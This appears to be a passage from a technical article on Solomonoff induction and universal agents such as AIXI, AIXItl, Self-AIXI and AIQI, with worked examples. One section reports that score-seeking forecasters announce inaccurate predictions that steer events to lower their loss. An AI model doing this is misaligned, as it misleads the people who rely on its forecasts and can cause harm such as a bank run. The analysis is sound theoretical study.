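The excess often stays finite even when the informed person's loss grows without limit. This happens if the source's probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from the critical values at which the best action changes. In the original coin bet, the source's probability is 0.5 and the critical value is 0.50000025, so the total excess is finite but can be very large. Hutter also describes a pair of sources whose probabilities for a 1 approach one half from opposite sides. Someone who has to guess each bit without knowing which source is real can make an unlimited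 number of extra errors.

No other method can improve much on the general limit. Hutter proves this with $2^n$ sources, one for every way of tilting $n$ coin tosses slightly towards 0 or 1. Any predictor guesses the direction of each tilt correctly half the time on average over all these sources. So every deterministic predictor has a source on which its extra errors reach at least half of Hutter's limit for counting errors.

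He also proves that the mixture's decisions are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no rival rule does at least as well on every source on the list and strictly better on one. If such a rival existed, its expected loss, averaged over the sources with their posterior weights, would be lower than that of the mixture's action, which is impossible because the mixture's action minimises this average. The result gives little guidance on which prior to use, because the same proof works for any positive weights.

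The limits can also be used to calculate how long a gambler may have to wait for a profit. In Hutter's example, a dealer throws one of two dice. One die has four white faces and two black, and the other has two white and four black. A fixed rule decides which die comes next, such as whether the next digit of $\pi$ is a 7. The gambler stakes 3 dollars per round on a colour and receives 5 dollars for a correct prediction. A gambler who knows the rule makes an average profit of a third of a dollar per round. One who uses the universal mixture will have a positive expected profit after about 230 rounds for each bit in the shortest description of the source, or 4,600 rounds for a 20-bit description. The wait is long because the profit is small compared with the random variation in each round.

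### Three games against an ideal predictor

All of these limits on loss assume that the source is on the list. Without that assumption, a predictor can forecast well and still decide badly. Another LessWrong discussion covered three games in which an ideal predictor, using the universal mixture, competes with a human who follows a computable method. The stream can be any sequence of bits, including an uncomputable one.

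| Game | Move in each round | Payoff | How far the human can get ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | Give a probability for the next bit | The logarithm of the probability given to the bit that arrives | By a constant amount at most |
| Even-money bets | Stake any part of one's money on 0 or 1 | Win or lose the stake | By a constant factor at most |
| Guessing | Call 0 or 1 | Win or lose one dollar, with debts allowed | Without limit |

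The first two games are almost the same, because the logarithm of a bettor's wealth can serve as the score. In the third, a predictor that always calls the bit with the higher forecast loses a dollar every round if the stream is built against it, as in Putnam's diagonal argument, so that every call is wrong. The human can call 0 every time, or 1 every time. The winnings of these two methods add up to zero, so at any moment at least one of them has no net loss.

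The forecasts on this stream are nevertheless very good. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which the forecast for the bit that arrives falls short of one half. By dominance over the fair coin,

$$\prod_t (1 - 2e_t) \ge w, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \sum_t 2e_t \le \ln\frac1w.$$

With a three-bit code for the coin, the errors $e_t$ add up to at most 1.04 over the infinite stream. The forecasts soon get very close to one half, and no computable forecaster could be sure of doing better.

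The predictor's earnings from those forecasts depend on the decision rule. In the game of even-money bets, a Kelly bettor stakes the fraction $2e_t$ of their money in round $t$ and always keeps at least an eighth of their starting money. In the guessing game, the rule "call the likelier bit" puts a full dollar at stake even when the forecast favors one bit only slightly. Someone who instead calls each bit at random, with the probability that the mixture gives it, has an expected loss of $2e_t$ dollars in round $t$. Their total expected loss over the whole stream is at most 2.08 dollars, provided the stream does not depend on the random draws.

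Random calls are a poor choice on easier streams. If the source is a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7 and the forecasts have converged, always calling 1 wins 40 cents per round on average, while random calls win 16.

A sceptical participant took the guessing game as evidence that we have no justification for using Solomonoff induction if the universe might be uncomputable. Others replied that the same trick defeats every deterministic way of guessing, so it isn't a specific objection to Solomonoff induction. They are right about deterministic rules, but Hedge chooses at random, and its regret stays limited even on a stream designed to defeat it. So the guessing game shows that someone with this payoff should sometimes use a different decision rule or different weights.

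### When the forecast changes the event

The hostile stream depends on the forecast, and in real life such dependence can also make a forecast come true. Suppose a newspaper publishes a daily forecast of the probability of some event. If the forecast is above 0.5, people react in ways that give the event a probability of 0.9, and otherwise its probability is 0.1. Published forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would then both be accurate.

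*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) calls such a forecast a *fixed point*. If $f(p)$ is the probability of the event after someone announces $p$, a fixed point satisfies $f(p) = p$. A continuous $f$ always has at least one fixed point, but an $f$ with a jump may have none. For example, if people react in the opposite way, a forecast above 0.5 makes the event unlikely, and every forecast is wrong by at least 0.4.

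The universal mixture does not choose between 0.9 and 0.1, since nothing in its definition compares the results of announcing one forecast with the results of announcing another. A mixture of two coins, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for the event, shows what settles the matter instead. Let the prior weights be 0.6 and 0.4:

1. The first forecast is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. This is above 0.5, so the event has a probability of 0.9.
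2. If the event happens, the weight of the first coin rises to 0.93 and the next forecast is 0.84.
3. If it does not happen, the weight of the first coin falls to 0.14 and the next forecast is 0.21. The event now has a probability of only 0.1, and more days without it are likely to follow.

The odds between the coins change by a factor of nine each day, so the calculation reduces to a random walk. The forecasts converge to 0.9 with probability 0.9 and to 0.1 with probability 0.1. Swapping the prior weights would swap these probabilities. The prior and the luck of the first few days determine which fixed point the forecasts reach, and they end up accurate at either one.

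The same thing happens to a model that people retrain on the results of its last forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),$$

with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If each new forecast is the probability that the last one produced, forecasts that start below 0.6 move to 0.1, and forecasts that start above it move to 0.9. Whoever sets the first forecast may therefore cause a bank run without intending to.

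### Forecasters that seek a better score

Unlike the universal mixture, a forecaster who accounts for their own influence and picks the forecast with the best expected score tends to make events easier to predict. In the newspaper example, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same expected log loss, 0.47 bits, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer either. If the lower probability is 0.2 instead of 0.1, an honest forecast of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.72 bits, so the forecaster announces 0.9 and makes the event likely.

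The score-seeker's best forecast is usually inaccurate. In the bank-run example, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing a run as certain produces a run with probability 0.946, which lowers the expected squared error to 0.054. The score-seeker therefore exaggerates, because making the outcome more predictable reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when $f$ varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, in which the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

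Better scoring rules can only partly fix this. If an event has two outcomes and there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects it, some rule makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes. But the penalties under such a rule must vary exponentially, so an error near one probability is penalized far more than the same error near another. No rule can guarantee this accuracy for events with three or more outcomes.

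In machine learning, *Performative Prediction* (2020) draws the same distinction for models that affect their own data. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from using it, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that result from using that model. For honest forecasts under a suitable score, the stable points are exactly the fixed points. The paper proves that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions on the loss. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which the only stable model has the highest loss, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in general neither property implies the other. So repeated retraining can settle on a model that forecasts the results of its own use as well as possible, even though using another model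 would make the results easier to forecast.

Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores these worries through a story about a forecasting machine. A machine that never recognises itself in its own model of the world might avoid the problem. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, John Maxwell (2019) considers a machine whose model may include "this thing called the Predict-O-Matic" as just another object. In his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, he argues that this may not be enough. If the machine has learned that some predictor's forecasts usually come true, that belief can produce self-fulfilling forecasts even though the machine does not recognise the predictor as itself.

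The universal mixture can contain something similar. No program on its list computes the mixture's exact forecasts, but a program can approximate them and then apply the readers' rule, giving 0.9 if the approximation is above 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. Such a program will fit the newspaper's stream well whenever the approximation is on the same side of 0.5 as the real forecast. If its weight becomes large, the mixture will move towards the fixed point on the approximation's side of 0.5, so the mixture can reach a self-fulfilling forecast sooner than a pool of simple coins would.

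## AIXI: adding actions that affect what is observed

The decision rules for bets and umbrellas apply when an action has no effect on later observations. Moving a chess piece, asking a question or turning a camera does affect what is observed next. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealised agent for such cases. It forecasts using a universal mixture and chooses actions in a separate step.

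### Environments that take actions as input

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes the agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. In cycle $t$, the agent writes an action $a_t$. The environment reads it and returns a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a number $r_t$, the *reward*. An environment is *passive* if the actions do not affect its percepts, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, and *interactive* if they do.

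A hypothesis is now a function $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, the probability of the percepts $e_1 \dots e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1 \dots a_t$. The only new condition is that a percept cannot depend on later actions. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which have no probabilities of their own. A hypothesis about a lever specifies what would follow a pull, and leaves open whether the agent will pull it. (Some later agents do put probabilities on their own actions.)

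The universal mixture has the same form as before:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

The weights change as before, with percepts in place of bits. The 1978 convergence theorem also holds for any fixed sequence of actions and any computable environment, with the same kind of limit on the total error. Hutter writes that the actions are "pure spectators" in the proof.

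### Where the averaging ends and the choosing begins

Let $R(\pi, q)$ be the total reward from the present cycle up to a fixed horizon when policy $\pi$ meets environment program $q$. AIXI takes the next action of the policy

$$\pi^* = \underbrace{\arg\max_{\pi}}_{\text{choosing}}\;\; \underbrace{\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(\pi, q)}_{\text{averaging}}$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and the sum includes every program that reproduces the percepts so far when it receives the actions so far. The averaging ends at the left edge of the sum. By then each policy has a single number, its expected reward, and the maximisation compares those numbers.

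The same agent can also plan one step at a time. If $h$ is the history so far, $k$ the present cycle and $m$ the last cycle that counts, AIXI's action is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \,\max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m}\, (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; \underbrace{\xi(e_{k:m} \mid h, a_{k:m})}_{\text{mixture's forecast}}.$$

All of the averaging over hypotheses is inside $\xi$, at the far right. The sums to its left average over possible percepts, and each maximum is a choice of action. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees $e_k$ before it picks $a_{k+1}$. Hutter proves that the two forms give the same action.

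Without the maxima, the AIXI formula would give the expected reward of a given sequence of actions. This is a forecast of the kind Solomonoff induction makes, extended to percepts that depend on actions. The maxima, the rewards and the horizon turn it into an agent.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent pulls a lever twice, choosing the left or the right one each time. Its mixture contains three environments. In the first, which has a prior weight of 1/2, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, with weight 1/4, only the right lever gives a reward of 1. In the third, also with weight 1/4, neither lever ever gives a reward.

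A policy specifies the first pull and what to do after each result, so there are eight policies. The table gives each policy's total reward in each environment and its average weighted by the prior.

| First pull | If it pays | If it does not | Left pays (1/2) | Right pays (1/4) | Neither pays (1/4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Left | Left | Left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
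| Left | Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Left | Right | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Right | Right | Left | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Right | Left | Left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Right | Right | Right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Right | Left | Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each row of the table is a policy, and each column except the last is an environment. Only the environments have weights. The agent uses them to average each policy's value across the environments. The last column lists these averages, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest one. The best policy that starts with the left lever is worth 1.25 and the best that starts with the right lever is worth 1.00, so the agent pulls the left lever.

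Suppose it gives no reward. That result had probability zero in the first environment, so that environment's weight drops from 1/2 to 0, even though the agent could have earned the most there. The other two environments now have weight 1/2 each. The agent pulls the right lever, which has an expected reward of 1/2. If that also gives no reward, all of the weight goes to the environment in which no policy earns any reward.

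Rewards change the weights only as data. A reward of 1 that every environment predicted with certainty leaves the weights unchanged, while a reward of 0 doubled the weight of "neither pays" because that environment had predicted it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* mentions AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that uses the same mixture but tries to minimize reward. The twin would choose the last row of the table, but given the same history, its posterior weights are identical to AIXI's.

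The planning also takes account of what the agent would learn. Suppose instead that a steady lever always pays 0.6, while a new lever either pays 1 every time or never pays, with equal prior weights. For a single pull the steady lever is better, at 0.6 against 0.5. With two pulls, it is worth trying the new lever first:

$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 1.3, \qquad \text{against} \qquad 2 \times 0.6 = 1.2.$$

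The agent gives up 0.1 on the first pull for information it can use on the second. The formula has no separate term for curiosity. The gain appears because each later maximum uses the forecast updated with the earlier percepts.

### AIXItl, which does search through policies

People sometimes describe AIXI as an agent that tries out programs and follows the most successful one. The description is a much better fit for AIXItl, the computable version that Hutter proposed in the same paper. Here $t$ is a limit on the computing time per cycle and $l$ a limit on the length of a program. (Hutter writes both with a tilde.)

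The programs that AIXItl searches are policies. In every cycle, each program reads the history and outputs an action together with a rating, its claim about how much reward it can expect to collect from now on. A program could attract attention by claiming too much, so AIXItl accepts only programs that come with a proof that they never overrate themselves. It works as follows:

1. Go through all strings up to a fixed length, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never claims more than its true expected reward.
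2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits, and modify the rest so that any program still running after $t$ steps stops with a rating of zero.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, receive the percept, and repeat step 3.

In step 4, AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest rating and does not average the policies. A different program may have the highest rating in the next cycle. Hutter contrasts this "best vote" with methods that take a weighted majority. The universal mixture still serves as the standard for the ratings, because "true expected reward" means expected reward under that mixture.

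If claims are judged against the three-environment mixture from the first lever example, a program that starts left and switches if the lever gives no reward may claim a value of up to 1.25. A claim of 1.5 can't be proved, so AIXItl would never run the program. If 0.9 is the highest value that can be proved for it, it loses to a program that starts right and claims 1.0, and AIXItl makes the worse choice. Hutter lists this as a limitation, since a program may act well without being able to justify its actions in reasonable time. Another limitation is that a program may have to continue a plan that a different program began, which he compares to taking over someone else's chess game in the middle.

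Even AIXItl chooses which program to follow by ratings of future reward rather than by past rewards, so it can switch at any time to a program it has never followed. Past rewards still matter because they are in the history that every program reads.

AIXItl's ratings are provably at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. AIXItl needs computing time of order $2^l \times t$ per cycle, plus an initial search through proofs that usually takes even longer. With 100-bit programs and a microsecond for each, one action would take about 40 quadrillion years.

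### A model and a planner: MC-AIXI-CTW

A more practical approach is to approximate the two halves of AIXI separately. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) call the mixture "learning" and the search over future actions "planning", and use a different algorithm for each. Their agent is called MC-AIXI-CTW.

For learning, it uses *context tree weighting* (CTW), which efficiently averages over a large family of models that predict the next bit from the last few bits. These models replace the computable environments, and simpler ones have more prior weight. CTW predicts the bits of both observations and rewards, and uses actions only as context.

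The agent plans with *Monte Carlo tree search* because the alternating formula has too many branches to calculate them all. With two actions and two possible percepts, looking 10 cycles ahead means about a million branches, and looking 50 ahead means about $10^{30}$. The agent draws imaginary futures from the model, adds up the rewards in each, and spends more of its later samples on the actions that have led to higher rewards. As it imagines each future, it updates the model on the imagined percepts, so its estimate of an action's value includes the benefit of any useful information the action would bring.

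The planner needs only the probability of the next percept, given a history and an action. Either a single environment or a mixture of environments can supply this, so the planner works the same way with both. Someone could replace the model without changing the planner, or change the rewards the planner adds up without changing how the model learns from a given history.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) by trial and error, without being told the rules. The opponent in such a game is part of the environment. Hutter took these results as an answer to critics who thought the theory could never lead to anything practical. Other systems have since learned far harder games. The results were evidence that the division into a model and a planner can work on small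 problems, but we can infer little from them about the ideal agent, because the tested agent's mixture left out nearly all the computable environments.

### Why good forecasts do not ensure good actions

A predictor learns the right answer after every forecast, whatever the forecast was, but an agent sees only the result of the action it took. Hutter illustrates the difference with environments in which only one of many actions earns a reward. If there are $2^{20}$ actions, any policy that starts without knowing which one is rewarded may need about a million attempts. In contrast, a predictor whose deterministic source has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ gives the observed bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times.

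Some mistakes are also permanent. In Hutter's "heaven and hell" example, the first action decides whether all later rewards are 1 or all are 0. The example has two environments, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, so no policy can do well in both. The limits on excess loss that hold for passive environments therefore have no general counterpart here. Hutter suggested counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, so that an action leading to hell counts as a single mistake. He claimed that AIXI's share of wrong decisions would tend to zero in every environment "of relevance".

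Hutter recognized that the convergence theorem is not enough to establish that claim. The theorem covers only the forecasts for actions the agent takes, but to choose well, the agent also needs accurate forecasts for the actions it rejects.

The steady lever shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent has 100 pulls, and the prior weight on "the new lever pays 1" is 0.01 instead of 0.5. Trying the new lever first is worth

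$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 99 \times 0.6 \approx 59.8,$$

and staying with the steady lever is worth 60. The agent therefore stays. The steady lever pays 0.6 under both hypotheses, so the payment changes no weights. The weight on the new lever is still 0.01 after 99 pulls, by which time there is even less reason to try it. If the new lever does pay 1, the agent ends up with 60 when it could have had 100, and yet every forecast it made about its own percepts was perfect.

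With a prior weight of 0.02, trying the new lever is worth about 60.2, so the agent tries it. Doubling a hypothesis's prior weight lowers the limit on a predictor's total log loss by one bit, but in this example the doubling makes a difference of 40 points.

### Universal priors that prevent exploration

Universal mixtures give every computable environment some weight, which might seem to protect against such cases. Jan Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it does not. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however silly, and any universal mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and that gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent departs from it. Then form the new mixture

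$$\xi' = \tfrac12\, \nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\, \xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This is also a universal mixture, because every computable environment still has some weight in it. The paper calls the corresponding prior *dogmatic*.

Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and scale rewards so that receiving the maximum reward in every future cycle has a total value of 1. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to every percept, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99 per cent. Any departure from $\pi$ has an expected value of at most about 0.0099. As long as $\pi$ has an expected value above 0.01, following it is the only optimal choice.

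The dogmatic mixture predicts very well. On every history that follows $\pi$, its forecasts equal those of $\xi$. On any other history, dominance limits its extra log loss to $\log_2(2/\varepsilon)$, which is less than 8 bits. So a change of prior that barely increases a predictor's loss can determine everything an agent does.

In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns 1/3 per bit on average, whereas random guesses would earn 1/2. The dogmatic prior has no such effect on an agent that cares only about the next reward, because a threat about the distant future cannot deter it.

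Another construction, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles and two actions, makes all policies equally good. The reference machine uses the first $m$ random bits of its program as a mask, and each bit determines whether the agent's action is swapped before the environment receives it. The environment therefore receives random actions whatever the agent does. The machine is artificial because all its programs must be longer than $m$ bits. One could require that a reasonable machine and the usual one can simulate each other with short programs. This would exclude the mask for long lifetimes, but it works less well against dogmatic priors, which need only short programs when $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$ are simple. It also doesn't specify which machine is "the usual one".

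A defender of AIXI can correctly object that an agent with a dogmatic prior is not making a mistake. Anyone who gave a probability of 99 per cent to eternal punishment for disobedience would be right to obey. The paper agrees that the behaviour is optimal for that prior. It argues that data eventually correct a predictor's bad prior, but an agent may never observe the data that would correct its own. It concludes that AIXI is a "relative theory", which depends on the choice of machine.

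They also show that some earlier claims about AIXI's optimality mean little. AIXI is Pareto-optimal, as the umbrella-carrier's decisions were, but so is every policy when the environments are interactive. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment gives full reward for the policy's action where the two first choose differently, and no reward for the rival's.

Adding exploration helps. The paper cites BayesExp, a policy by Tor Lattimore that sometimes explores for its own sake. In every computable environment, and with any reference machine, the average gap between its expected future reward and the best available one goes to zero. But BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where every policy is as good as the best one. This standard seems poorly suited to an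 agent whose mistakes are irreversible, and the paper leaves open what a good standard would be.

### What a history that ends is worth

The probabilities a semimeasure assigns to the next observation can sum to less than one. We can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends or as a gap in the forecast, and the choice doesn't affect a predictor's output. An agent, however, has to compare histories by their value, so it needs a value for histories that end.

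Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The cautious action pays 1. The risky action pays 2, but each time there is a chance of 1/2 that the history ends before the payment. A reward in cycle $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its amount. Always taking the cautious action is worth 1. The value of always taking the risky one depends on what stands in for the missing rewards. If each of them counts as $c$, the risky policy is worth

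$$\tfrac23\,(1 + c),$$

so the agent takes the risk whenever $c$ is above 1/2.

| Treatment of an ended history | $c$ | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death: count only the rewards already received | 0 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with pessimism: assume the lowest reward that can occur | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescale the forecasts so that they add up to one | 2 | 2 |

The first row is AIXI's standard definition of value. The second comes from interpreting the leak as ignorance. The semimeasure represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability, and the agent judges a policy by its value under the worst of them. Wyeth and Hutter calculate this value with the *Choquet integral*, which extends expected values to non-additive probabilities. They prove that it agrees with the standard definition if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible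 reward. In the example the lowest reward is 1, so the two definitions give different values and lead the agent to act differently.

If the leak is read as death, subtracting 3 from every reward can change which policy the agent prefers, whereas it lowers the value of all policies equally if histories never end. In the example, the subtraction makes the cautious policy worth $-2$ and the risky one $-1/3$, because an early end now saves the agent from further losses. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on such "suicidal" agents.

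They know of no strong argument that the leak tends to match an agent's real chance of dying, which fits Sterkenburg's view of semimeasures as mainly a formal device. They admit that the other reading does not by itself justify pessimism either. Pessimism's clearest advantage is that an algorithm can approximate the pessimistic value from below under fairly general conditions, while the standard value does not in general have this property once rewards can be negative.

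An agent cannot easily learn from experience whether a risky action will end its history, because it never observes its own end. If it survives ten such actions, a hypothesis on which each had a one-half chance of ending the history loses a factor of 1,024 in weight relative to one on which they are harmless. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, but every agent still able to update has evidence of this kind, even if it survived only by luck.

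Wyeth and Hutter replace rewards with a *utility function*, which gives a value to each whole history, whether or not it ends. They require that events in the distant future make little difference to the value, because otherwise there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once and receives $1 - 1/t$ if it does so in cycle $t$, with no discount for delay. Pressing it at some point is better than never pressing it, but whatever cycle the agent picks, the next one would be better.

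## Agents that average over policies, returns or their own actions

AIXI assigns weights only to environments and chooses among policies by maximising value. Three later agents built on Solomonoff's method use different mixtures. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues described Self-AIXI, which keeps a second mixture, over policies. Kim and Lee introduced AIQI, which averages predictors of its own future reward, in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which uses a single mixture to predict both its actions and its percepts.

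| Agent | What it averages | Data that change the weights | What selects the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Environments | Percepts | Highest expected reward, with all later actions planned |
| Self-AIXI | Environments and, separately, policies | Percepts for environments, the agent's own actions for policies | Highest expected reward if later actions follow the policy mixture |
| AIQI | Predictors of future reward | Totals of reward received | Highest predicted reward, with occasional random actions |
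| Joint AIXI | Hypotheses about actions and percepts together | Actions and percepts | Highest expected reward, with all later actions planned |

### Self-AIXI's forecast of itself

AIXI plans every later action before it takes the next one. Self-AIXI plans a single step. For each action open to it, it estimates the reward to come if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as it usually does. This requires a forecast of its own behaviour, which comes from a mixture $\zeta$ over policies:

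$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_\pi \omega(\pi \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \omega(\pi \mid hae) = \omega(\pi \mid h)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)}.$$

The second formula is the usual update for posterior weights, with policies as the hypotheses and the agent's own actions as the data. The percept $e$, which includes the reward, does not appear on the right-hand side. If the list contains every computable policy, $\zeta$ is a Solomonoff predictor for the agent's actions.

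The agent then takes the action

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_\pi \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, Q^\pi_\nu(h, a),$$

where $Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$ is the expected reward from taking $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards in environment $\nu$.

Suppose exactly one of two levers pays 1 on every pull, and the agent considers each lever equally likely to be that one. It averages over two equally weighted policies, one that pulls left with probability 0.8 and one that pulls left with probability 0.2. The agent pulls left and gets nothing. The first policy's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because that policy gave the pull a probability of 0.8 and the mixture gave it 0.5. The weight would also have risen to 0.8 if the lever had paid.

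The missing reward shifts all the weight in the other mixture to "right pays". If two pulls remain, pulling right earns 1 now and pulling left earns 0, and the last pull adds an expected 0.32 in either case. So the agent pulls right, although its self-model gave that pull a probability of only 0.32 and the policy with the most weight gives left the higher probability. A policy's weight in the self-model measures how well it describes the agent, not how much reward it would earn.

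### When the self-model is wrong

If the agent keeps pulling right, the right-leaning policy gains nearly all the weight and the predicted probability of a right pull approaches 0.8. It can't go higher because the agent's real policy, which is now to pull right every time, is not on the list. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that the list contains the agent's own policy. Game theorists call this kind of assumption a *grain of truth*.

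This condition is hard to satisfy because adding the agent's policy to the list changes the mixture, which changes the estimated values, which may change the policy. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting lists meet the condition. Later work, including *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, avoids this circularity with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that use the same device.

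Catt and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and one more, Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. On the histories that Self-AIXI produces, the expected gap between its value and the best value under the environment mixture goes to zero.

The first assumption is not enough by itself, as a small game shows. In each round, the agent pulls left or right twice. Pulling left first gives a reward of 0.3 whatever the second pull is. Pulling right twice gives 1, and pulling right then left gives 0. The agent knows these rules. It has two policies on its list, and both start every round with left. They differ only in what they would do after a first pull of right. The policy with weight 0.2 would pull right again, and the policy with weight 0.8 would pull left.

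Starting with right therefore has an expected reward of $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, which is less than 0.3, so the agent starts with left in every round. Both policies predict this, so their weights never change. But if the agent started with right, it would pull right again, since that gives a reward of 1 and left gives nothing. The policy with weight 0.2 therefore describes the agent exactly. The agent gets only 0.3 per round because it wrongly predicts its own second pull, and it never makes the pull that would correct the prediction. AIXI plans both pulls and gets 1 per round.

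The additional assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its shortfall from the optimum must not be much larger after the actions it rejects than after the ones it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this assumption holds outside some exotic cases, but Kim and Lee consider it unjustified. The two-pull game supports their view, since nothing in it is exotic except perhaps the prior weights.

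Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of the two agents, both using context tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two. These results suggest that self-prediction can save planning effort on small problems, but they don't test the convergence theorem, because its assumptions are about the ideal agent.

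### AIQI: forecasting the return directly

Self-AIXI still has a model of the environment. AIQI has neither that nor a mixture over policies. It applies Bayesian averaging to the *return*, the discounted total of future rewards:

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and $H$ is the number of steps included in the return. If the rewards are between 0 and 1, the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return in that range too. AIQI rounds the return down to a multiple of $1/M$, written $z_t$.

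A *return-predictor* takes a history and an action and gives a probability to each possible value of $z_t$. AIQI's mixture $\psi$ averages many return-predictors and reweights them by the probability each gave to the return that arrived. The estimated value of an action is the mean of the resulting forecast,

$$\hat Q(h, a) = \sum_z z\, \psi(z \mid h a).$$

The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

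Suppose two predictors have equal weight. After a left pull, the first assigns probability 0.9 to a return of 0.8 and probability 0.1 to a return of 0.1. The second swaps these probabilities. The estimated return for the left lever is then 0.45, so if the estimate for the right lever is 0.4, the agent pulls left. If the return is 0.1, the second predictor's weight rises to 0.9, the estimate for left falls to about 0.23, and the agent switches to right. Rewards change the weights here because the mixture predicts them, and the second predictor gained weight because it had put more probability on the low return that occurred.

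A return depends on the rewards from $H$ steps, so when the agent acts at time $t$, the return that followed its previous action is not yet available. AIQI therefore uses $N$ separate mixtures, with $N \ge H$, and each handles every $N$th step. With $H = 3$ and $N = 4$, the mixture used at time 13 learns from the returns at times 1, 5 and 9. The last of these depends on the rewards at times 9, 10 and 11, so it is complete by time 13.

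### What the AIQI theorem requires

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is *strong asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal*. In every environment $\nu$ of a given class, with probability one,

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty}\, \big(V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{AIQI}}_\nu(h_{<t})\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $V^*_\nu$ is the best expected return that any policy could get from the present history onwards. The theorem puts these conditions on the agent's settings:

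| Setting | Condition | For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a random action, $\tau$ | At most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | At most 0.001 |
| Rounding levels, $M$ | At least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | At least 1,000 |
| Horizon, $H$ | Later rewards carry at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the total weight | 66 steps |
| Period, $N$ | At least $H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | At least 104 steps |

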